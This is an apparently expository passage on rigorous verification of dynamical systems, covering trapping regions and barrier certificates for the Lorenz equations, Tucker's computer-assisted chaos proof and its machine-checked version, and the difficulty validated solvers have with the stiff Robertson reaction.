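
This is largest at $x = 0$ and $z = 11.2$, where it equals about 33,451. The trapping ellipsoid is

$$28x^2 + 10y^2 + 10(z - 56)^2 \le 33{,}451.$$

A trajectory that starts inside the ellipsoid cannot leave, since $V$ would have to rise where it only falls. On such a trajectory, $|x|$ never exceeds 34.6, $|y|$ never exceeds 57.9, and $z$ stays between $-1.9$ and 113.9. Outside any slightly larger ellipsoid, $V$ falls at a rate bounded away from zero, so every trajectory that starts there enters the larger ellipsoid in finite time.

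*Rigorously proven chaos in chemical kinetics* uses such an ellipsoid to turn the Lorenz equations into a model of a chemical reaction. Concentrations cannot be negative, so the model shifts $x$ and $y$ by 100 and $z$ by 10, which is more than enough to keep all three positive forever.

Other quadratic functions give other traps. *Automatic Generation of Bounds for Polynomial Systems* (Röbenack, Voßwinkel and Richter, 2017) derives several with computer algebra, including a sphere of radius 39.25 around $(0, 0, 38)$, which lowers the upper bound on $z$ to 77.3. Moving the centre down to about $z = 36.1$ reduces the radius to 38.2. A trajectory that starts in several traps at once can never leave their intersection, which is smaller than any of them.

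A random search by Röbenack and colleagues found no suitable function with different weights on $y$ and $z$. Such weights leave an $xyz$ term in $V'$. This term takes both signs and outgrows all the quadratic terms far from the origin.

These bounds are also robust to disturbances. Suppose we add a disturbance vector to the right-hand side of the equations, with length at most 1 and free to change at any moment. Repeating the calculation for the sphere shows that a radius of 39.75 is then enough, only half a unit more than before, even though the same disturbance would soon make it impossible to say where on the attractor the state is.

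### Invariant sets and barrier certificates

In general, the set where $V(x) \le c$ is invariant if

$$f(x) \cdot \nabla V(x) < 0 \quad \text{wherever } V(x) = c,$$

because a trajectory could leave only by crossing the surface in the direction of increasing $V$. If the model has disturbances, the inequality must hold for each of their allowed values.

A barrier certificate uses the same idea to prove that no trajectory from a set $X_0$ of allowed initial states ever reaches a forbidden set $X_u$. It is a function $B$ that is at most zero on $X_0$, positive on $X_u$, and decreasing along trajectories wherever $B = 0$, so $B$ can never become positive along a trajectory that starts in $X_0$.

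Makino and Berz's starting box, of half-width 0.01 around $(15, 15, 36)$, provides an example. Suppose that states with $z \ge 80$ are forbidden, and take

$$B = x^2 + y^2 + (z - 38)^2 - 1541.$$

$B$ is about $-1{,}090$ on the starting box and at least $42^2 - 1541 = 223$ on the forbidden set. The surface $B = 0$ is a sphere of radius 39.26, just outside the trapping sphere, so $B$ decreases along trajectories there. Trajectories from the box therefore never reach the forbidden set, even though they soon spread too far apart for anyone to predict their positions.

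### Searching with sums of squares

Finding a suitable function by hand takes skill, and for a complicated system it may be hopeless. Goluskin (2018), in *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimization*, turns the search into an optimisation problem. To bound a quantity $\Phi$, such as $z$ or $x^2$, the computer looks for a polynomial $V$, a number $\lambda > 0$ and the smallest possible $C$ such that, for every state,

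$$V - \Phi \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad C - V - \lambda\, f \cdot \nabla V \ge 0.$$

The second inequality implies that any excess of $V$ over $C$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t/\lambda}$, so the set $V \le C$ is invariant and attracts every trajectory. The first inequality implies that $\Phi \le C$ throughout this set.

Testing whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. The computer therefore requires something stronger but easier to check, that each of the two polynomials is a sum of squares. The trapping sphere has a proof of this kind short enough to verify by hand. With $V = \Phi = x^2 + y^2 + (z - 38)^2$, $\lambda = 1/2$ and $C = 1540.27$, the second polynomial is

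$$C - V - \lambda V' = 9x^2 + \tfrac{5}{3}(z - 7.6)^2.$$

For larger problems, the computer writes the polynomial as $m^T Q m$, where $m$ is a list of simpler polynomials, such as $1, x, y, z, x^2, xy$, and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when, for a suitable list, some such $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues. For a fixed $\lambda$, finding $V$, $C$ and $Q$ together is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with good solvers. Goluskin repeats the search for different values of $\lambda$.

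The resulting bounds can be much tighter than those from quadratic functions. Wherever Goluskin could compare them with the true extremes, polynomials of degree four or six were enough to get at least three digits right.

A solver works with rounded numbers, so its output alone is not a proof. Parker (2024) warns in *The Lorenz system as a gradient-like system* that solvers can report success on problems that have no solution. He therefore uses interval arithmetic to prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one.

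For smaller values of $r$, Parker found a polynomial $V$ that rises along every trajectory of the Lorenz system at a rate of at least $(y - x)^2$. Since $V$ cannot grow without limit on a bounded trajectory, $y - x$ must tend to zero, and the trajectory approaches a resting point. This rules out chaos and periodic orbits for all $r$ from 0 to 12, whereas earlier proofs had reached about 4.6. Numerical searches have found no periodic orbits below about 13.9, but their absence between 12 and 13.9 has not been proved.

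### Higher dimensions

The computation needed for the search rises steeply with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree eight, $Q$ has up to 35 rows for three variables, 715 for nine and about 4.6 million for a hundred. Goluskin's largest example is a nine-variable model of a fluid. With quadratic functions, a hundred variables need only about a hundred rows, so the search takes far less computation, but the bounds are looser.

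*A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems* (2024) automates the search for bounds on systems whose quadratic terms cancel in the derivative of the ordinary squared distance, as $-xz$ and $xy$ do in the Lorenz system. For Lorenz, it reduces the radius of an earlier general-purpose bound from 101.33 to 39.25. This is no better than the sphere already known, but the method requires no insight into the particular equations.

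*Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities* (2026) relaxes this condition. Its example is a four-variable relative of the Lorenz system, with $-xz$ in the equation for $y$ and $2xy$ in the equation for $z$. These terms cancel if $y$ has twice the weight of $z$, but not if the weights are equal. The method proves that the state eventually comes within 50.94 of the origin and stays there. In 1,000 simulations, the corresponding value was 42.34. The true limit lies between the two, so the bound is at most about 20% too large. The example has only four variables, far fewer than a weather model.

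### Tucker's proof that the attractor exists

A trapping region doesn't show that the motion inside it is chaotic. The ellipsoid calculation also works at $r = 10$, where Parker proved that every trajectory comes to rest. At $r = 28$, simulations suggested a chaotic attractor but couldn't rule out that trajectories eventually settle into a very long cycle. Stephen Smale put this question on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Tucker (2002) answered it in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* by proving that the attractor exists, is chaotic, and persists if the coefficients change slightly.

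Tucker studied where trajectories cross the horizontal plane $z = 27$, which contains the two unstable equilibria that the trajectories circle. A trajectory that crosses this plane downward usually returns and crosses it downward again. The return map takes each of these crossing points to the next, so it reduces the continuous three-dimensional motion to repeated steps in two dimensions.

**The trapping region.** Tucker's program begins with one square of the plane, 1/128 wide, and encloses all trajectories from it until they return to the plane. It then adds every grid square that the returning set touches, and repeats the computation for each new square. This process was not guaranteed to stop at a usefully small set, but it stopped at 7,260 squares. Every trajectory from these squares returns to one of them or to one of their mirror images. The equations are symmetric under a change of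 sign of $x$ and $y$, so the mirror images needed no separate computation.

To follow a square, the program moves it to a parallel plane a short distance away, encloses the result in a rectangle, and repeats. It uses Euler's method with rigorous error bounds, which is far cruder than the Taylor methods used for long trajectories. Whenever a rectangle grows beyond a fixed size, the program cuts it up and follows the pieces separately, which limits the wrapping effect. The Lorenz equations shrink volumes by a factor of almost a million per time unit, so the pieces overlap in a thin strip, a contraction that a single large box would not show.

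**Directions and stretching.** To prove chaos, Tucker also had to show that nearby trajectories separate. The program attaches to each square a cone of directions at least 5 degrees wide and computes how the return map turns and stretches the cone. If the image of a cone doesn't fit inside the cones of the squares where it lands, the program widens those cones and recomputes. When this process ends, any small displacement that points into a cone will point into a cone after every later return.

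Tucker was surprised to find that returns in some regions shrink these displacements instead of stretching them, with computed lower bounds on the stretching factor as low as 0.12. But trajectories reach the worst regions only after passing close to the origin, which stretches displacements enormously. The program verified that, after an initial stretch, every sequence of returns divides into blocks of at most 31, and that displacements grow by a factor of more than 2.79 over each block. This guarantees an average growth of only about 3% per return, which is enough to prove chaos, although the measured average is roughly a doubling.

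The factor has to exceed 2 because trajectories passing on opposite sides of the origin go to different wings of the butterfly, which can cut a line of starting points in two. If the line has more than doubled in length since the last cut, the longer piece is still longer than the whole line was then. The longer piece therefore keeps growing from one cut to the next, until its images spread over the whole attractor.

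The time between crossings has no upper limit, because trajectories slow down near the origin, which is an equilibrium. Some approach it forever and never return to the plane. A program that advances in steps cannot handle these trajectories, so Tucker's program stops when a rectangle enters a cube that extends 0.1 from the origin in each direction.

Inside the cube, he used a change of coordinates that makes the equations almost exactly linear. In a linear system the exit point has a formula. Take a cube scaled to reach from $-1$ to $1$, in coordinates where the first component grows as $e^{11.8t}$ and the third shrinks as $e^{-2.67t}$. A trajectory that enters at the top with first component $u$ leaves through a side after a time $\ln(1/|u|)/11.8$, at height

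$$|u|^{2.67/11.8} \approx |u|^{0.23}.$$

The time goes to infinity as $u$ approaches zero, but the exit height stays well defined. Its slope goes to infinity, which causes the enormous stretching. Tucker proved that the true motion differs only slightly from this linear one, and added the difference to his error bounds. The program then resumes outside the cube. The computation took about 100 hours on 20 workstations.

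### Why short flights are enough

The proof covers infinitely many returns, but the program follows each set through only one, so the exponential growth that ruins long enclosures has no time to build up. A flight between crossings lasts about three quarters of a time unit on average, and distances roughly double in that time. Long flights occur only near the origin, where the program switches to the formula.

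After each flight, the program checks that the set has landed in the trapping region and then discards the set. If every point of the region returns to the region, all later returns also land there. The stretching bounds extend to later returns in the same way.

This works because the program discards the information about which square a trajectory came from. A conventional enclosure has to keep that information to predict the position, and it grows exponentially as a result. Tucker's method avoids this growth but has to examine every square. For the three-dimensional Lorenz system, whose return plane is two-dimensional, this took thousands of squares. In twenty dimensions, a grid with only ten divisions per axis would have $10^{20}$ boxes, although an attractor may occupy only a small fraction of them.

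### Immler's machine-checked version

Tucker's proof depends on his C++ programs, in which he found and fixed some bugs. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, rebuilt the main computation in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. He wrote a new solver and proved in Isabelle that any enclosure it returns is correct. He then merged the 7,258 lines of results from Tucker's program into 400 larger pieces and ran the solver on them.

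The solver confirmed that trajectories return to the trapping region, that the cones map into one another, and that the stretching is at least as strong as specified in the data. The run took six and a half hours on 22 processor cores, or about 132 hours of processor time. Tucker's own program took about 30 hours on a laptop processor, though the machines differed.

The machine-checked part doesn't yet cover the whole theorem. The bounds inside the cube around the origin are assumed, based on Tucker's written analysis. Immler used only an unverified program to test whether the stretching accumulates fast enough, and he did not formalise the argument that these numerical facts imply a chaotic attractor exists. The result also relies on the compiler and on Isabelle's translation of the solver into executable code. Still, the numerical core of the proof, where a programming error would be hardest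 for a reader to notice, now has an independent and much stronger check.

### Where the state may be, but not when

An invariant set proves a system safe only if it contains every allowed starting point and no part of the forbidden region. For trajectories that start in Makino and Berz's box, the trapping sphere proves that $z$ never reaches 80, but it can't rule out 60 because it contains points with $z$ above 60. A tighter invariant set might rule that out, since simulated trajectories stay below 50.

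The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Every trapping ellipsoid above contains the two unstable equilibria around which the attractor's wings turn. Yet the attractor comes no closer to them than about 1.56, according to calculations reported in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* (Goluskin, 2016). Proving that trajectories avoid these points requires an invariant set with holes around them, such as Tucker's region.

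No invariant set can show which resting point the trajectory is circling at $t = 100$, because the set would have to contain one wing and exclude the other, and trajectories keep crossing between the wings. For a box of starting states, there may be no single answer, since the true reachable set eventually spreads over the whole attractor. For a single exact starting point there is one, but finding it requires a long, high-precision computation of the trajectory.

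By Tucker's theorem, almost every trajectory that approaches the attractor spends a fixed, positive share of its time near each part of it. So if the forbidden region contains a small ball around some point of the attractor, almost every such trajectory will eventually enter the region. The theorem doesn't give the time of first entry, which is what matters for a safety question with a deadline.

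### Proved bounds on time averages

How often a chaotic system visits a dangerous region is a question about statistics, and some statistical questions have rigorous answers for all time. The method in Goluskin's 2016 paper uses the fact that, on a bounded trajectory, the rate of change of any smooth function $V$ averages to zero, because

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T V'\,dt = \frac{V(x(T)) - V(x(0))}{T}$$

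and the numerator stays bounded. To prove that the long-run average of a quantity $\varphi$ is at most $U$, it is therefore enough to find a $V$ such that $U - \varphi - V'$ is never negative. This condition is again a search for sums of squares.

For the average of $z$ in the Lorenz system, a suitable function is

$$V = \frac{1}{72}\left( \frac{x^2}{20} + \frac{y^2}{2} + \frac{z^2}{2} - 27z \right).$$

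Inserting the equations gives

$$27 - z - V' = \frac{(x - y)^2}{72} + \frac{(z - 27)^2}{27} \ge 0,$$

so the long-run average of $z$ cannot exceed 27. Goluskin credits the first proof of this bound to Malkus. The same identity also gives a bound for finite times. Within the trapping sphere, $V$ varies by less than 17.6, so the average of $z$ over any period of length $T$ is at most $27 + 17.6/T$. Over 1,000 time units, that is 27.02. The guarantee becomes tighter as the horizon gets longer, whereas a bound on the position becomes looser.

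The bound cannot be lowered if it must hold for every starting point, because $z = 27$ at the two resting points and a trajectory that starts there stays there. But these points are unstable, and on simulated chaotic trajectories $z$ averages about 23.5. For every average he examined, Goluskin also found that some resting point or periodic orbit has a larger value than the chaotic trajectories. A bound that holds for every trajectory is therefore always somewhat loose for typical ones.

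Goluskin bounded the averages of 18 products of powers of $x$, $y$ and $z$, and validated the computed bounds with interval arithmetic. For $y^4$, relative to its value at the resting points, the proved upper bound fell from 18.8 with a $V$ of degree four to 4.18 with degree ten. The largest average he knew of, on a periodic orbit, is 4.15. Raising the degree doesn't always improve the validated bound, because larger problems are numerically harder. For $z^4$, the bound rose from 1.1158 with degree eight to 1.1168 with degree ten.

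Such an average can answer a safety question about frequency. Whenever $z \ge 45$, $z^4$ is at least $45^4$, so the long-run share of time spent at or above 45 is at most

$$\frac{1.1158 \times 27^4}{45^4} \approx 0.145.$$

No trajectory of the Lorenz system spends more than 14.5% of its time there in the long run. This kind of bound is useful when harm accumulates, as with wear on a machine, but not when a single visit is fatal.

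### Noise can make statistics computable

A bound on an average gives less information than the full long-run distribution of the state. For some systems, no algorithm can compute that distribution, even with unlimited time. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) cites an example with a single variable. The obstacle, which is distinct from chaos, is that a system with infinitely fine detail in its state can simulate a computer with unlimited memory. Its long-run behaviour may then encode questions that no algorithm can answer.

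Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved that a little random noise removes this obstacle. Their system moves in discrete steps within a closed, bounded region, and each step is followed by a uniformly distributed random displacement of size at most $\varepsilon$. For almost every $\varepsilon$, however small, an algorithm can compute all the basic long-run distributions to any desired accuracy. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) explains that this is possible mainly because noise leaves only finitely many such distributions, clearly separated from one another, so an exhaustive search can find them all.

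Noise also limits how much information the system can store. If the state lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has size $10^{-6}$, only about a million states remain distinguishable, which is about 20 bits. If the noise is Gaussian and the equations are simple enough, the time needed to compute the ergodic measure grows only polynomially with the number of digits required, once the accuracy is finer than the noise. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) shows that, for systems with one variable, the memory needed grows even more slowly, polynomially in the logarithm of the number of digits.

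These theorems show what is possible in principle, but their time bounds contain constants that depend on the system and the noise level and could be enormous for a system with many variables. The theorems also assume that the noise is random with a known distribution, whereas in reachability analysis a disturbance may take its worst allowed value at every step. Such a disturbance may push a system into a dangerous state that it would almost never reach under random noise, and the system's long-run distribution then gives no guarantee.

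## Robertson's chemical reaction: the cost of stiffness

Robertson's reaction is a standard test problem for stiff solvers. It has three variables, like the Lorenz system, but isn't chaotic. The version in Geretti and colleagues' 2026 comparison of verification tools starts from one exactly known point and has no disturbances. The true reachable set at any given time is therefore a single point, and all the width of an enclosure comes from the computation.

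The equations are

$$x' = -\alpha x + \beta y z, \qquad y' = \alpha x - \beta y z - \gamma y^2, \qquad z' = \gamma y^2,$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the concentrations of three substances. The first substance slowly turns into the second. The second quickly turns either into the third or, with the third's help, back into the first. At the start $x = 1$ and $y = z = 0$, and the horizon is $t = 40$. The constant $\alpha$ is always 0.4, and the other two have three settings:

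1. $\beta = 10^2$, $\gamma = 10^3$
2. $\beta = 10^3$, $\gamma = 10^5$
3. $\beta = 10^3$, $\gamma = 10^7$

In setting 3, the stiffest, $y$ climbs to about 0.0002 within 0.002 time units. After that, its production and consumption almost cancel, and it changes as slowly as $x$ and $z$ do. By $t = 40$, about 98% of the material has become $z$, and $y$ has fallen to about 0.000008.

### The fast rate

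The speed of the fast process follows from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the right-hand side. One of its eigenvalues is zero, because the sum $x + y + z$ never changes. The other two solve

$$\lambda^2 + (\alpha + \beta z + 2\gamma y)\,\lambda + 2\gamma y(\alpha + \beta y) = 0.$$

When the coefficient of $\lambda$ is large, one solution is close to minus that coefficient and the other is small. Small deviations of $y$ from its balance therefore decay at a rate of about

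$$\Lambda = \alpha + \beta z + 2\gamma y.$$

With $y = 0.0002$ and $z = 0$, setting 3 gives $\Lambda \approx 4{,}000$ per time unit. The rate falls as $y$ is used up, to about 1,140 by $t = 40$.

Adding up the actual rate over the whole horizon gives about 62,000, compared with 160,000 if the rate were 4,000 throughout. The corresponding totals for settings 1 and 2 are about 2,500 and 25,000. Both settings have the same $\gamma/\beta^2$, so $x$ and $z$ follow practically the same slow curves, while the fast process is ten times faster in setting 2.

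Euler's method is stable only for steps up to $2/\Lambda$, so it would need at least 31,000 steps in setting 3. An ordinary implicit method damps the fast process at any step size, so after the first moments its steps only need to be short compared with the slow changes. Steps of 0.1 are short enough, which makes about 400 steps in total.

### Steps, times and widths

The tools had to reach $t = 40$ with an enclosure in which $x + y + z$ has a width below $10^{-5}$. Each cell gives the results for settings 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

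| Tool | Time in seconds | Steps | Width of $x+y+z$, in units of $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 111 / 450 / 594 | 10,000 / 49,850 / 123,675 | 2.5 / 9.4 / 3.8 |
| CORA | 151 / 239 / 310 | 16,501 / 22,494 / 25,960 | 5.8 / 8.8 / 8.3 |
| DynIbex | 831 / 5,589 / 6,432 | 13,949 / 114,836 / 147,066 | 9.6 / 7.9 / 7.6 |
| JuliaReach | 25 / 92 / 217 | 33,430 / 170,575 / 320,181 | 0.015 / 0.0011 / 0.00065 |
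| KeYmaera X | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 326 / 326 / 326 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, and its 326 steps are steps of a logical proof. The other four tools step through time.

DynIbex takes about eight times as many steps in setting 2 as in setting 1, and Ariadne and JuliaReach take about five times as many. Some accuracy settings also differ between the runs, so stiffness may not be the only cause. Ariadne's developers capped its step size at 0.004, so the 10,000 steps it took in setting 1 were the fewest possible.

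In setting 3, the average of $h\Lambda$, where $h$ is the step length, is 62,000 divided by the number of steps. It is about 0.2 for JuliaReach, 0.4 for DynIbex and 0.5 for Ariadne. CORA averages 2.4, which is above the limit of 2 for Euler's method, and its step count hardly depends on the setting. This is probably because CORA can replace the equations at each step with linear ones and bound the difference. Linear equations have an exact solution in terms of exponentials, so the decay stays in the computation. Even so, CORA took about 65 times as many steps as an ordinary implicit method, which took 400.

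Fewer steps don't always mean less time. In the previous year's comparison, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, list 71,117 steps and 3,810 seconds for JuliaReach in setting 3. In 2026 it took 4.5 times as many steps but needed only 217 seconds, after its developers had switched to another variant of the algorithm and changed the tolerances. The other tools' times barely changed, so a faster computer is not the explanation. (The 2026 commentary still credits JuliaReach with few steps and a long run time. That wording dates from 2025 and doesn't fit the new results.)

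### The conserved sum

Adding the three equations gives

$$x' + y' + z' = 0,$$

since every term appears once with each sign. KeYmaera X proves essentially this, by symbolic calculation. It doesn't compute a trajectory, so it has no rounding errors, no steps in time and no stiffness. The result holds for all time and for all values of the constants, even negative ones, and one proof covers all three settings.

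The proof doesn't show how the material is divided among the three substances. It would also be consistent with $x$ staying at 1 forever, or with $x = -4$ and $y = 5$. A short additional argument shows that the concentrations can't become negative when the constants are positive, because $y' = \alpha x \ge 0$ where $y = 0$, $x' = \beta yz \ge 0$ where $x = 0$, and $z$ never falls. Together with the constant sum, this confines each concentration to the range from 0 to 1, but it doesn't prove a safety limit such as $x \le 0.05$ at $t = 40$. The invariant also doesn't show that a solution exists for all time. If $\gamma$ is negative, $y$ can go to infinity in finite time while the sum stays constant.

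The widths of the other tools' enclosures are also widths of the sum, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of the separate concentrations. For example, if an enclosure consists of the states $(0.5 + e,\, 0,\, 0.5 - e)$ with $|e| \le 0.1$, the sum is exactly 1, although $x$ ranges over an interval of width 0.2. This cancellation can occur in tools that track how the variables depend on one another, such as JuliaReach, which evaluates the sum directly on its Taylor models.

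The sum is also the one quantity whose errors stiffness does not reduce. Its eigenvalue is zero, so errors in it never decay, whereas the fast process quickly damps errors in $y$. This fits the widths from Ariadne and JuliaReach, which started small and grew throughout the run.

### Why validated solvers need short steps

The main obstacle is the rough enclosure, the box that must contain all trajectories throughout the step. As the earlier example of $x' = -1000(x - \cos t)$ showed, the simplest test for such a box limits $h\Lambda$ to about 1. The test uses only which velocities occur in the box, not where they occur, so it doesn't account for the decay.

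In setting 3, take a state early in the reaction with $y$ at its balance value of 0.0002, and a box that extends $10^{-6}$ to either side in $y$. At the edges of the box, $y$ moves back towards the middle at a speed of about $4{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.004$. The test has to allow for a state in the middle moving at 0.004 in either direction. In 0.001 time units, such a state would move four times the distance to the edge of the box, so the test fails, although the real $y$ hardly moves. A proportionally wider box doesn't help because the velocities at its edges grow too.

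When the test fails, DynIbex halves the step and tries again. Walawska and Wilczak (2015), in *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations*, describe a better test, which uses a Taylor polynomial of order $m$ to predict the motion and needs a box only for the remainder. On the equation $x' = -\Lambda x$, this test can succeed as long as

$$(h\Lambda)^{m+1} < (m+1)!.$$

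With $m = 9$ the limit on $h\Lambda$ is about 4.5, and with $m = 19$ it is about 8.3. Higher orders therefore reduce the number of steps, but only roughly in proportion to the order, and each step takes more computation.

An implicit formula for the rest of the step doesn't remove the problem either. For $x' = -\Lambda x$, expanding the solution backwards from the end of the step gives the exact relation

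$$x(t) = (1 + h\Lambda)\,x(t+h) + \frac{(h\Lambda)^2}{2}\,x(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is some unknown time during the step. The ordinary implicit Euler method drops the last term. A validated solver has to keep it, and all it knows about $x(\tau)$ is that it lies in the rough enclosure. If that is the interval from $-\rho$ to $\rho$, the term contributes an uncertainty of

$$\frac{(h\Lambda)^2}{2(1 + h\Lambda)}\,\rho$$

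to the result. At $h\Lambda = 100$ this is about $50\rho$, so the final bound is some 50 times as wide as the rough enclosure, while the true solution has shrunk by a factor of $e^{100}$. The bound is narrower than the rough enclosure only for $h\Lambda$ below about 2.7.

To reduce overestimation, Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot use affine arithmetic, which represents quantities as sums of shared error terms to keep track of how they depend on one another. This removes the needless growth that interval arithmetic causes in an Euler step for $x' = -x$. It can't do the same for $x(\tau)$, because the rough enclosure doesn't record which starting state leads to which later state.

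### Better implicit formulas

The Hermite–Obreschkoff method makes the remainder smaller by using $p$ time derivatives of the solution at the beginning of the step and $q$ at the end. According to Walawska and Wilczak, the remainder is that of a Taylor series of order $p + q$, divided by the binomial coefficient $\binom{p+q}{q}$, which is 184,756 for $p = q = 10$.

The remainder grows as the 21st power of $h$, so at equal accuracy the steps can be longer only by a factor of the 21st root of 184,756, or about 1.8. This factor approaches 2 at higher orders. *An Interval Hermite-Obreschkoff Method for Computing Rigorous Bounds on the Solution*, which introduced the validated version, also reports better stability than Taylor methods at the same step size and order. But the solver must still find a rough enclosure first, and it shortens the step whenever it can't.

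Walawska and Wilczak applied the idea to the equations for how a trajectory depends on its starting point. In low dimensions, their method takes 9/8 as much computation per step as the older one. In their application, a chaotic system, it took enough longer steps to make the whole computation slightly faster.

DynIbex uses implicit Runge–Kutta formulas, which combine several velocities within the step. Its developers chose a fourth-order implicit formula for Robertson's reaction, but DynIbex still needed 147,066 steps in setting 3. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot had proposed using such formulas to find the rough enclosure as well, but in their published experiments they used a third-order Taylor method for that part. They wrote that the benefit for stiff problems still had to be shown. Their proposed test also contains a remainder that they evaluate over the whole rough enclosure,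 so it has the same difficulty with $x(\tau)$.

Another limit comes from solving the implicit equations. DynIbex starts with an interval for each unknown velocity $k$, inserts it into the right-hand side, and intersects the result with the old interval. For the implicit Euler method on $x' = -\Lambda x$, one such pass is

$$k \leftarrow k \cap \bigl(-\Lambda(x + hk)\bigr).$$

The interval on the right is at least $h\Lambda$ times as wide as the old one. If $h\Lambda$ exceeds 1, the iteration gains little or nothing.

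The remainder also takes a lot of computation. Its formula has one term for each way of nesting derivatives of the given order, which makes 1,842 terms at order 11. The computation needed for each term rises steeply with the number of variables, so Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot expect the method to be efficient only for small systems.

Rounding can also change the formula itself, since a coefficient such as 1/3 has no exact binary representation. *Runge-Kutta Theory and Constraint Programming* (Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2018) replaces each coefficient with a narrow interval that contains it, which preserves properties such as stability but doesn't make the remainder smaller.

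### Methods that keep the decay

A solver can avoid losing the decay by building it into the shape of the enclosure. Rauh, Westphal and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential Enclosure Techniques for the Computation of Guaranteed State Enclosures in ValEncIA-IVP*, look for bounds of the form

$$x_i(t) \in e^{[\lambda_i] t}\,[x_i(0)],$$

where $[\lambda_i]$ is an interval of possible rates. The solver starts with a guess for the rates, computes the range of $x_i'/x_i$ over the resulting enclosure, and uses this range as the new $[\lambda_i]$. For $x' = -1000x$ the quotient is exactly $-1000$, and a single step can have any length.

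The division fails if the enclosure of $x_i$ contains zero, and the method works best when the equations are stable, nearly linear and almost independent of each other. Rauh and colleagues developed it for machines under feedback control, which engineers often design to have these properties. Robertson's reaction fits poorly because two of its concentrations start at zero, and $y$ later stays near a balance between production and consumption instead of decaying on its own. The quotient $y'/y$ then contains the terms $\alpha x/y$ and $-\gamma y$, which again multiply a small relative uncertainty in $y$ by a number of order $\Lambda$.

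A more general approach starts from an approximate solution and bounds the distance to the true one. In *Global, rigorous and realistic bounds for the solution of dissipative differential equations*, Neumaier (1993) noted that earlier solvers had to take very small steps on stiff systems because their initial bounds resembled Euler's method. His bounds use the logarithmic norm, which can be negative when nearby trajectories approach each other.

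The equation $x' = -1000(x - \cos t)$ shows the advantage. Take $\cos t$ as the approximate solution. The deviation $e = x - \cos t$ satisfies

$$e' = -1000e + \sin t,$$

so once $|e|$ is at most 0.001, it stays there forever. This proof needs no time steps at all. With a numerical approximation, each step adds some new error. If every step also halves the error from earlier steps, Neumaier's theorem limits the total to twice the largest error added in a single step, or to the initial error if that is larger.

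For Robertson's equations, the logarithmic norm can't be negative, because it is never below the real part of any eigenvalue and one eigenvalue is zero. Using the constant sum to eliminate a variable removes the zero eigenvalue, but the choice of variable matters. Early in setting 3, eliminating $z$ gives a logarithmic norm of about $-0.6$ for ordinary distances, whereas eliminating $x$ gives about $+830$. By $t = 40$, both are positive, at about $+6$ with $x$ eliminated and about $+180$ with $z$ eliminated. With $z$ eliminated, rescaling $y$ by a factor of about 50 makes the norm slightly negative. A solver would therefore have to adapt its coordinates as it goes. Neumaier's method allows this, and he expected it to have no step size restrictions on stiff problems, but he left the numerical tests to a later paper.

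### Steps that grow with time

Solutions of stiff equations become smooth after the first moments, so a Taylor series should be able to cover long stretches. Joris van der Hoeven (2018), in *On high precision integration of stiff differential equations*, explains why in practice it can't. The usual method computes the series from the current state, and a small error $\varepsilon$ in the state changes the coefficient of order $i$ by roughly

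$$\frac{\Lambda^i}{i!}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\Lambda = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-16}$, the error in the tenth coefficient is already about $3 \times 10^7$, even if the true coefficient is close to 1. The solver must therefore take very short steps to keep this error term small.

His remedy is to compute the coefficients of the fast variables in the opposite order. For $x' = -\Lambda x + g(t)$, where $a_i$ and $g_i$ are the coefficients of $x$ and $g$, the equation gives

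$$a_i = \frac{g_i - (i+1)\,a_{i+1}}{\Lambda}.$$

The method sets a late coefficient to zero and works back to the earlier ones. Each division by $\Lambda$ reduces the error. The step can then grow in proportion to the time already covered, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the solution is.

The draft also contains algorithms for certifying the results with such growing steps. It calls efficient reliable solvers for stiff equations a long-standing open problem. The method would need some adaptation for Robertson's reaction because it assumes that the fast rates are constant, and in this reaction they depend on the state.

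### Following the slow curve

When the fast and slow processes are clearly separated, a proof can sometimes avoid time-stepping through the stiff part. In *Rigorous numerics for a singular perturbation problem*, Czechowski does this for the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a simplified model of nerve impulses. A small number $\epsilon$ sets the speed of the slow variable, so the system becomes stiffer as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Where the fast variables are nearly at rest, the flow expands so strongly in some directions that a validated solver's error bounds grow rapidly.

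Czechowski covers this region with isolating segments, which are boxes that trajectories enter through some faces and leave through others while moving steadily forward in one direction. To verify a segment, the computer checks only the direction of motion on its faces. He uses a validated solver for the fast jumps between these regions. Together, the two methods prove that certain periodic orbits and travelling pulses exist for every $\epsilon$ from zero up to an explicit value, whereas the classical theory covers only "small enough" values. The theorems do not enclose the trajectories from every allowed start.

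The same idea works well for Robertson's reaction, and for setting 3 the check is short enough to do by hand. For each $z$, let $Y$ be the value of $y$ at which production and consumption balance, ignoring the tiny contribution of $y$ to the total:

$$\gamma Y^2 + \beta z Y = \alpha(1 - z).$$

Once a trajectory enters the strip of states with $y$ between $0.999Y$ and $1.001Y$, it stays there for all time. On the upper edge, $y$ falls at a speed of at least 0.1% of $\alpha(1-z)$, while the edge falls at less than 0.02% of $\alpha(1-z)$, so no trajectory can leave upwards. On the lower edge, $y$ rises while the edge falls, so no trajectory can leave downwards either.

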